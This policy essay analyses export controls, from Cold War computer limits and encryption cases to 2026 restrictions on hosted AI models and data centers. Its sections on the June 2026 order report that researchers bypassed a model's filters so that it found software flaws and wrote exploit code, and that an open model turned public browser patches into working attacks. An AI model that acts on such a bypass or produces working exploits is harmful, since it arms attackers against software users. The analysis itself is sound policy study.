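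A company can submit a claim with evidence such as foreign catalogs, photographs or trade articles. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assesses it with advice from other departments, and the Secretary of Commerce decides. Even if the item meets all four criteria, the President can keep the control on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the supply.

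Part 768 covers only items controlled for national security purposes, and it is out of date. In June 2026 it still cited the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, and still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO allies, as controlled countries. The 2018 act has a milder statement of policy, that controls by one country on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective" and should be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. An exporter can cite that statement, but it includes no criteria for proving wide availability abroad and no procedure for getting a decision.

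### Why the test did not apply to encryption

In November 1996, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Exporters might have expected to benefit from the foreign availability test, which the State Department had not had to apply, because they could have cited the many foreign encryption products as evidence.

President Clinton excluded encryption from the foreign availability rules in Executive Order 13026, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) quotes. He found that encryption exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources, and that examining the facts about foreign products in public or in court would expose classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products but did not have to.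 Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations still contains this exclusion.

Clinton's first finding makes sense given the control's purpose. According to the National Research Council, one of its two main purposes was "to delay the spread of strong cryptographic capabilities", and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run. The delay helped them as long as most people abroad used weak encryption or none, even if a determined government could buy a strong product elsewhere. American companies made much of the world's popular software, so a feature they left out was missing from most computers. As late as 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration made a similar argument that controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

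Outsiders cannot assess the second finding, which conveniently kept the exporters' best evidence out of court. But foreign products still influenced policy. The Bureau also described the relaxed rules of 2000 as a response to developments in the international market.

### Computer limits that ordinary chips overtook

The longest US test of the availability argument involved powerful computers, which can forecast the weather but also help design submarines and simulate nuclear explosions. The Commerce Department measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) reports that in 1992 the department required a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS.

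From 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries that worried officials but were not under a near-total ban, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the performance level above which exporting a computer to a tier 3 country required a license. It combines McLoughlin and Fergusson's figures with those in official notices such as the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

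| Start date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from January 2000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) |

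The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in just over six years because ordinary chips kept exceeding it. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), collected manufacturers' figures in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In October 1999, a single AMD Athlon processor ran at 2,130 MTOPS, already above the limit for military buyers. A computer with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors reached 8,983, well above the civilian limit that had applied until that summer. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, an exporter would have needed a license to sell any of them to military buyers in China, and many of them to civilians there.

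Officials tried to keep limits current by basing them on products that manufacturers had announced but not yet sold. In 1999 they chose 12,300 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor Intel machines to reach 12,251 by mid-2000. The limits still went out of date quickly. In October 2000 the Federal Register notice called 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level", and three months later President Clinton tripled the limit.

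By 2006 officials had given up on MTOPS. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS explained that MTOPS counted simple operations that cheap multimedia chips handled well, which could overstate a computer's scientific performance by a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish between machines built from ordinary chips and vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more useful to weapons designers.

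The new measure counts only high-precision calculations and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. A vector machine reached the new limit of 0.75 trillion weighted calculations per second at a peak of about 0.83 trillion, while a machine built from ordinary chips reached it at 2.5 trillion. To justify the level, the Bureau of Industry and Security partly cited Chinese computers that were built by linking ordinary machines and were already among the world's 500 fastest. This was better evidence of foreign availability than officials had offered for the earlier increases.

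### The auditors' objections

A 1997 defense law required the President to report to Congress before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government of sales to tier 3 countries. Each report had to cover foreign supply, possible military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO reviewed these reports and repeatedly found them inadequate.

In 1999 the administration argued that computers below the new limits were too widely available to control. GAO replied that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". It also found less foreign supply than the President's report implied. American companies and their partners dominated the market, and the report's foreign examples were German and Japanese firms whose governments had similar export controls. The new supply came mainly from American manufacturers, who could export most processors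 freely.

The government had already let American companies sell the chips, and it now argued that this made it pointless to require licenses for computers built from them. This was not foreign availability under part 768, which requires a source outside the United States. The argument may still have been right, because the origin of the chips made no difference to a buyer in Moscow. But the government could have restricted American chips, whereas it had no direct power over a Japanese factory.

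The 2002 increase also rested on a bad forecast. President Bush's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early that year, and named ten companies that would make them. Each server would come close to 190,000 MTOPS. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO reported that by May only one of the ten, Unisys, was producing such a server. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign availability because industry "had made its case informally."

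GAO found little sign of foreign competition for these sales either. According to the Defense Department, Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no such systems to China, Russia or India in 2001. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS. The American limit was now almost seven times as high, well above the level needed to match competitors.

The State Department admitted gaps in the report but defended its main conclusion, arguing that buyers could get the same power by linking weaker computers into clusters. GAO could hardly dismiss this argument, since its own *Export Controls* (2000) had called the system ineffective for that reason. However, a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. GAO showed that officials had relied on poor evidence when they raised the limits and had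 sometimes raised them too early, but it did not show that the old limits could have lasted.

### Anthropic's comparison of June 2026

Anthropic used a version of the availability argument in its dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models.

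Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

Only Kimi K2.7 would count under part 768, because the other seven models are American and the US government could restrict them too. Kimi meets the first three criteria fairly easily. Anyone can download it, it comes from China, and copies cost almost nothing, although users need suitable hardware to run it.

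Whether Kimi is of comparable quality depends on the order's purpose. If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to keep foreign users from getting the results in Amazon's report, Kimi made the order pointless. But Kimi was no substitute for the underlying model's full hacking ability, which he may have wanted to keep from foreign intelligence services. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic's comparison therefore supports lifting the control on Fable 5, as long as the filters hold, but not on Mythos 5.

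Anthropic also did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance it received, which makes the comparison harder for outsiders to judge. A model that can confirm a flaw in a short piece of code may not be able to find it unaided in a large program.

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating such bypasses. One of its four criteria is how much more a bypass lets the user do than existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. This treats availability as a matter of degree, which suits AI better than a yes-or-no test. But the scale counts American tools as well as foreign ones, so a low score would not show that a foreign buyer could do without American suppliers.

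### How far open models trail closed ones

Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on a few flaws, but that does not make the two models equal overall. Researchers usually measure the wider gap by taking an open model's score and working out how long ago a closed model first reached it.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. It found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The gap in scores between open and closed models was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

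Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. In its data, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. On 3 December it put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model in the Kimi series, 93 days behind the closed models and put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind them.

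Open models are further behind in hacking, the ability that led to the June order. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rated GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

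Gaps on individual benchmarks can differ a lot from these averages. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, includes one gap of about ten months, which an earlier Kimi model closed. A government that looked only at the tasks where open models do best could conclude that a control was useless when it still withheld important capabilities.

By September, an open model was only two points behind Fable 5 on another general index, according to Mozilla. But the index rated Fable 5 as customers receive it, with a weaker model answering the requests that its filters block, so a similar score does not mean that the open model matches the underlying model.

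A model that is months behind the leading models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants to do this can already get a capable tool outside American control, however far ahead the best closed models are.

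### What a delay is worth

Part 768 considers whether a foreign product is available now, so one expected in six months does not count. An American developer might release a hosted model that a foreign rival matches six months later. If the government blocks foreign access after two months, the control can keep the capability from foreign attackers for at most four months, and it cannot undo what they did in the first two. If the developer had sold copies of the weights, early buyers would still have them, and the control would not delay those buyers at all.

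The value of those four months depends on how quickly software companies repair their flaws. If they can use the model to find and repair the worst ones by month five, the control eliminates the three months, from month two to month five, that attackers would otherwise have had to exploit them. If the repairs take until month nine, the control cuts the attackers' time from seven months to three. If nobody repairs anything, it only postpones the attacks. This assumes that the companies can still use the model.

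After month six, the control still costs the developer sales, but buyers can get the same capability from the rival. Foreign availability is therefore a strong reason to lift the control in month seven but a weak one in month three. An official who lifts it in month three because the rival is "only a few months behind" gives up three of the four months in which it would have kept the capability from buyers.

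GAO made much the same criticism of the computer limits. In *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, Westin (2001), a GAO managing director, told senators that President Clinton had raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS almost a year too soon, because the Defense Department did not expect other countries to reach that level by linking smaller computers together until the end of 2001. In the meantime, tier 3 countries could freely buy American computers capable of running all but four of the 194 military applications identified in a government-sponsored study.

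For AI, the value of a delay depends heavily on which estimate of the gap is right. The table shows what the published estimates imply for a control that starts two months after a model's release.

| Source and ability measured | Lag behind closed models | Delay the control can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 93 days | About 1 month |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | 2 months |
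| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months |

Lutnick acted much faster than in this example. He imposed the June order three days after the models' release, when nearly all of the possible delay remained, and withdrew it after 18 days. If the aim was to withhold the underlying model's hacking ability, foreign availability can't justify ending the order so soon, because open models were probably still months behind. But withdrawing the order did not give up all of the remaining delay, because attackers abroad still could not easily use the model's full ability. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved organizations, and Fable 5's filters blocked most dangerous requests.

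The example also leaves out later models. By month six the American developer may have released a better model. A control that names only the old one, as Lutnick's letter did, would not cover it. The 2025 rule on weights avoided this problem with its rising threshold.

A control may also help the rival catch up sooner, as the extra research by Chinese firms cut off from American products suggests. If foreign customers who lose access to an American model pay for the rival's instead, the rival may match the American model in month five, and the control would gain three months instead of four.

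## Controls that cannot be enforced

Critics often call export controls "unenforceable", a word they use for three different problems. An item may be so easy to copy that nobody can stop it from spreading. A court or a statute may prevent officials from applying the control. Or nobody may be able to check whether a particular export violates it. Each has its own possible remedies, and a government can sometimes solve the problem by controlling something else.

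### Programs and weights that anyone can copy

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for strong encryption. Copies soon reached users abroad over the internet, although the State Department still treated such software as a munition. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which the press could sell abroad without a license. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

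The State Department defended this distinction between paper and disk in court. It had let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption source code but not a diskette with the same code. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court accepted that machine-readable code would make it easier for foreign intelligence sources to encode their messages. It would, but someone could remove most of the difference by typing in the code from the book. After the Commerce Department also refused Karn a license, the court ordered a hearing on whether the book and the diskette really differed for someone who wanted a working encryption system.

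The government could not recall PGP once it was abroad, so in that sense the export control on it had failed. But the government could still control the encryption in the American products that most people abroad relied on.

Open-weight models are as hard to recall as the encryption software PGP. PGP's source code was exported as a printed book, but AI developers can post weights online because the exclusion for published material also covers public websites. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill about 670 million printed pages, while a connection of one gigabit per second can download them in a little over two hours.

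Until closed weights are leaked or released, they sit on servers that one company and its partners control. A government can regulate those companies and require them to guard the servers, as BIS did in the 2025 rule. To stop open weights from spreading, however, it would have to forbid the developer to publish them, which in the United States raises a free speech question.

### Source code, weights and free speech

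Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and wanted to publish its source code. He argued that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning he needed the government's permission before he could speak. A federal district court in California agreed, first about the State Department's rules and then about the Commerce Department's. In May 1999, an appeals court upheld the second decision by two votes to one.

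The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the First Amendment protects it, even though a computer can also run it. The Commerce Department could refuse a license whenever an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy interests, a standard the court called "little better than no constraint at all." A licensing system for speech can survive if it limits how long officials may delay, offers quick court review, and makes the government go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed because disputes between departments had no firm deadline and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

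These objections were mostly about procedure, so under the majority's reasoning the government might have kept a license requirement for source code if it had added deadlines and judicial review. The dissenting judge would have upheld even the existing rules, because most people use encryption code to protect their messages rather than to express ideas.

In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew its opinion and agreed to rehear the case before more judges. After the Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original three judges, and the department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code online.

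Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable ruling. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed licenses to post programs on his website. A district court ruled against him in 1998 because it considered source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 a different appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in controlling it. The government must also show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met that standard.

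In Karn's case, however, the district court had ruled for the government. It found that the government was regulating the diskette for what it could do, and it refused to second-guess the President's foreign policy judgment, even if the same algorithms were available abroad. Together, the three cases made the controls legally risky, but they did not establish that the government could never require a license for source code.

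No court has decided whether model weights count as speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train and run models, since engineers write and discuss them as text. They argue that it probably does not protect the weights, since nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and even specialists understand little of how the numbers work together. They compare weights to object code, which computers execute and people can hardly read.

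Mark and Scher also say that the appeals court in Bernstein's case denied protection to object code. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the majority based its reasoning on source code and upheld an order that also covered object code, because it could not separate the parts of the regulations. The comparison with object code therefore rests more on common sense than on a ruling.

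A developer could reply that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so it is harder to separate what it does from what it expresses than it is with encryption. A university group that publishes weights for other researchers to study would have an especially good case, since Bernstein won partly because cryptographers used code like his to communicate. Even if courts did protect weights, Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive with the right procedural safeguards. The First Amendment is therefore a stronger objection to a badly designed control on weights than to such controls in general.

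### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Hosted access raises a different legal problem because the developer keeps the weights and the user receives only answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three advisory opinions on cloud services before Lutnick's letter of June 2026. The table compares their conclusions with his position.

| Date | Situation | Official position |
|---|---|---|
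| January 2009 | A customer rents computing power | The provider exports nothing unless it also sends controlled software or technology |
| January 2011 | A cloud provider's foreign administrators may see customers' controlled data | The provider makes no deemed export, because it is not the exporter of the data |
| November 2014 | A customer uses a program in the cloud without downloading it | The provider does not export the software, though it may export technology |
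| June 2026 | A foreign person uses Anthropic's hosted models | Anthropic needs a license |

DeButts (2014) thought that the third opinion, together with the first two, fully explained how providers could serve foreign customers without a license. The reasoning had critics from the start. ExportLawBlog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) observed that BIS had made the customer the only possible exporter and said this was hard to reconcile with the usual idea of exporting. But companies relied on the opinions for years, and all three were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the order on 30 June 2026.

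The Harvard Law Review essay finds little support in the regulations for Lutnick's assumption that access to a model releases it to the user. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology to the viewer, and that merely being able to access the technology is not a release.

The department's best argument concerns distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving someone access to it starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

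The essay replies that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good reply to the part of the order that covered foreigners inside the country, but it is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so a limit on heavy automated use would address it without treating a single question from a Canadian programmer as an export.

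A BIS advisory opinion is easier to reverse than a statute. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) points out that the Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly address remote access, a gap the bill is meant to close.

The House passed its version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, on 12 January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent the bill to its banking committee. It was still pending at the end of June, and the Senate is not known to have voted on it since. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

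The Treasury Department has clearer authority over services, so it may be able to impose a control that would be legally doubtful in another department. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, because the statute behind them applies to economic transactions in general, not only exports. But that statute excludes informational materials, the exclusion Legion cited, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

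### Conditions that nobody can check

Even with clear legal authority, Lutnick's order would have been difficult to follow, because Anthropic could not reliably tell Americans from foreign persons. An email address or payment card does not prove citizenship, and an internet connection shows at most where someone is. Even a passport would not be enough, because someone with a Brazilian passport could be a lawful permanent resident of the United States, whom the export rules do not treat as a foreign person, or a tourist, whom they do.

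Anthropic said only that it could not separate the two groups at short notice. Given more time, a developer could build a system like the identity checks that banks routinely run, though it would put off many users and the developer would have to hold sensitive documents. Cloud companies had little reason to prepare for such checks, since BIS had told them in 2009 that they did not need to ask customers their nationality.

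A control on weights alone would have been easier to follow, since employers already have to check their staff's immigration status. But as Rozenshtein warned, it could have barred some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Under the partial permission of 26 June, Anthropic no longer had to establish each user's nationality, which it had no way to check. It only had to confirm that the user belonged to an organization on the government's list, which was feasible. A similar condition would not have worked for Fable 5, a product for the general public.

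Governments also have trouble checking whether conditions are met. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, complained that BIS had a budget of about $200 million, roughly the cost of a few fighter jets. That budget had to cover licensing and enforcement for every kind of dual-use export. More money would help inspectors follow physical goods, but they still would not see what a customer of a foreign data center does with rented chips.

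Officials and legislators have therefore asked companies to do much of the checking. BIS's January 2026 conditions for selling certain chips to China required buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reportedly went further and told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). A revenue share is easy to check, but a provider could meet the target and still rent thousands of chips to a Chinese laboratory.

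### From model weights to data centers

In November 2026 BIS removed the list entry for weights and, in the same rule, restricted data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS did not present the restriction as a replacement for the entry, and it had controlled chips all along. But the rule dropped a control on easily copied files and extended one on machines. Machines are harder to copy than files, and a large data center is also hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity.

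Exporters need a license to supply such a data center with advanced chips if it will provide these companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is equal to about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

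That is not much computing power for training. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the minimum in the old entry for weights. They could, however, run a finished model for many customers. A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several sites, but Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a single system. Truly separate sites count separately, but they are much less useful for training one large model.

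The test depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, not on anyone's nationality. It treats a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese, but not a Chinese engineer at a German company. A data center can check a parent company's location more easily than a person's citizenship because companies have ownership records, but a determined buyer can use a shell company to hide its owner. BIS therefore expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate indirect ownership too.

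The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large, ordinary industry from the controls, but compliance is hard to check. The same chips can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a data center owner may not be able to tell which they are doing.

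The rule avoids much of the legal dispute over hosted access because its license requirement applies to supplying the chips, which BIS plainly can control, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes it as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services without fully abandoning it.

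BIS has less direct power over data centers that already have their chips. Those serving such customers may face restrictions on future exports if they do not get a license by 17 February 2027. This threat is much weaker for a company that plans to stop buying chips than for one that needs new ones every year. BIS can also pressure governments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and new license requirements.

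### What a leaky control can achieve

More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. Enforcement has been poor, and some critics argue that a control evaded on this scale is worthless.

Chip controls can still have an effect when some chips get through, because quantity matters. A laboratory that gets half the chips it wanted takes about twice as long to train the same model. The Chinese firms that Liu and colleagues studied imported far less of the restricted products, even counting imports from other foreign suppliers. Udinmwen cites a chip markup of $2.8 million to explain why buyers still take the risk. A large markup means that a control has made chips more expensive, but it also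 rewards people who evade the control.

The critics' argument is stronger for weights, because one leaked copy can supply everyone. If twenty companies hold a model's weights and each independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With only two companies, it is about 10 percent. Limiting the number of holders can therefore make a leak much less likely, even though it can't guarantee secrecy.

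A late leak also does less harm. In the same example with twenty companies, the weights have about a 60 percent chance of staying secret for six months, and by then open models would probably perform almost as well.

With hosted access, a developer can limit the damage after an export control fails. If a foreign intelligence officer opens an account through a company in a friendly country, the developer can close the account once it notices. The officer loses access to the model but keeps the answers, which could be used to distill a copy if there are enough of them. Imperfect checks are therefore more useful for hosted models than for weights, if the developer looks for suspicious accounts.

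Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the control harms everyone else. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, and it expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them on chips abroad. The rule seems to have affected behavior within weeks, before most data centers had to comply. But the total includes both business that BIS wanted to stop and sales that may go ahead once licensed, and all of it is a cost to the cloud companies. The June order, by contrast, left no gap for foreign users to exploit, because Anthropic shut out its American customers as well.

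## Controls that block defenders

An export control that some attackers evade can still be worthwhile if it slows attackers more than everyone else. Controls on computer security tools may do the opposite, because honest users apply for a license and wait while attackers don't. Since attackers and defenders need the same tools, these controls deny protection to the people they are meant to protect, which gives governments another reason to relax them.

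A bank in Lisbon might hire experts in Boston to break into its network and report how they did it, a service called penetration testing. Their software has to avoid detection, get past the bank's protections and run commands on its machines, as a thief's would, so an export control aimed at thieves also covers the experts.

Blocking defenders is a different harm from lost sales. In *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016), the Commerce official in charge of export controls told Congress that a control on hacking tools would affect more than companies' "economic bottom-line" and could also hamper the country's ability to share what it needs for cyber defense. The argument is weaker if defenders have a good substitute or can get a license within hours.

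### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives showed that Western companies had sold surveillance technology to the fallen governments. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016) reports that Britain and France had faced particular criticism over such exports, and that each proposed a new control. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". Wolf named Hacking Team of Italy, Gamma of Germany and Vupen of France as examples of companies whose products the members had in mind.

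The definition requires intrusion software to be designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or alter the normal course of a program so that the program carries out someone else's instructions.

The members controlled the tools that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone who forwarded an infected email abroad could have unknowingly become an exporter.

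*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) objected that the definition confused a technique with one of its uses. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts programs and changes how they run so that engineers can repair and monitor them. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by changing how Windows ran. These examples fit the second part of the definition, altering a program, better than the first, defeating its protections. But companies later told the Commerce Department that many legitimate products do both.

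Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer, since surveillance depends on that. Their definition would have exempted most security research, but it would have excluded tools that break in to destroy data rather than steal it.

### The American proposal of 2015

In May 2015 the Commerce Department for the first time published Wassenaar entries as a proposal for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a license for every destination except Canada and allowed almost no license exceptions. It included a presumption of denial for products that supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. It also covered penetration testing products, many of which companies could already export under an encryption exception.

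The most troublesome part concerned technology, which the Bureau took to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". When a researcher privately reports a flaw, the maker often needs an explanation of exactly how an attacker could use it. That explanation could have counted as technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher might have needed a license to help a foreign company repair its product.

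Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, predicted that it would need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. They thought the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and some conversations between colleagues. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) pointed out that Wassenaar did not require controls this broad and that Britain's version did not restrict the reporting of flaws. The Commerce Department could therefore have solved part of the problem on its own, for example by adding license exceptions.

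The department received more than 260 comments, and Wolf called virtually all of them negative. Companies had an interest in avoiding licenses, but Wolf reported similar objections from government agencies that manage cybersecurity. The agencies' objections make this evidence more convincing than the satellite makers' estimates of lost sales, although the comments were predictions about a rule that never took effect.

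Meanwhile, the control did little to stop the companies it was written for. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's data, which revealed customers in more than 20 countries, including Sudan. Symantec, a security company, told Congress that Italy had given Hacking Team a blanket license to export worldwide. A surveillance company in one country could thus sell freely under the same international entry that alarmed defenders in another.

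### How the 2017 wording cured most of the problem

In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had asked Wassenaar to delete the control on technology. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, reports that the American delegation could not get members to accept even a narrower wording at the December meeting. The members agreed on a revision a year later.

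| Part of the entry | Problem with the 2013 wording | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | "Operation" of, or "communication with", intrusion software could cover products that remove or analyze it | "Command and control" replaced both terms |
| Updates | Products that repair or update programs could count as tools for intrusion software | Software limited to updates that the system's owner authorizes became exempt |
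| Technology | Explaining how to exploit a flaw could require a license | Disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents became exempt |
| Definition of intrusion software | Covered techniques common in legitimate software | None |

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that the old wording could have delayed the response to the WannaCry attack by days or weeks. She said the control had already caused harm because researchers who weren't sure what it covered censored themselves.

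The exemption for disclosure and incident response applied only to technology. A researcher could explain an attack to the company repairing the flaw, but the software that directed the attack was still on the control list. In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Symantec's Bill Wright still criticized the underlying definition as too broad.

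The US rule, published in the Federal Register as *Information Security Controls* (2021), added the revised entries to the control list along with a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send tools as well as technology to most countries without a license. In countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, private recipients can still qualify if they are disclosing a flaw or responding to an incident. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception* (2022), more than eight years after Wassenaar created the entry.

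The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the rule to add only 170 license applications a year nationwide, at a total cost of $2,520. Google alone had expected thousands under the 2015 proposal. BIS based its new estimate on rough trade averages and counted only the time needed to fill in the form, not the time lawyers would spend deciding whether a company needed a license. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the revision removed most of the burden.

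The 2017 revision relaxed the control in countries that had already adopted the 2013 entry, as most members had. In the United States, the 2021 rule was formally a new control because the 2015 proposal had never become law. American researchers had persuaded the government to relax the control before it applied to them.

### Defenders cut off in June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order of 12 June 2026 had no exemption for defensive use. Chatham House notes that the order barred cyber defenders in partner countries from using the models it covered. Because Anthropic shut those models down for everyone, American organizations that had been using Mythos to find and repair flaws lost access too.

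The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had recently taken a more lenient view of similar work. In its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), it told a penetration tester with foreign clients that running testing software from a server in the United States was not an export. In that case an American operated the tool, whereas a foreign user of Mythos 5 instructs it directly, but in both cases the software stays on an American server and works for a foreign customer.

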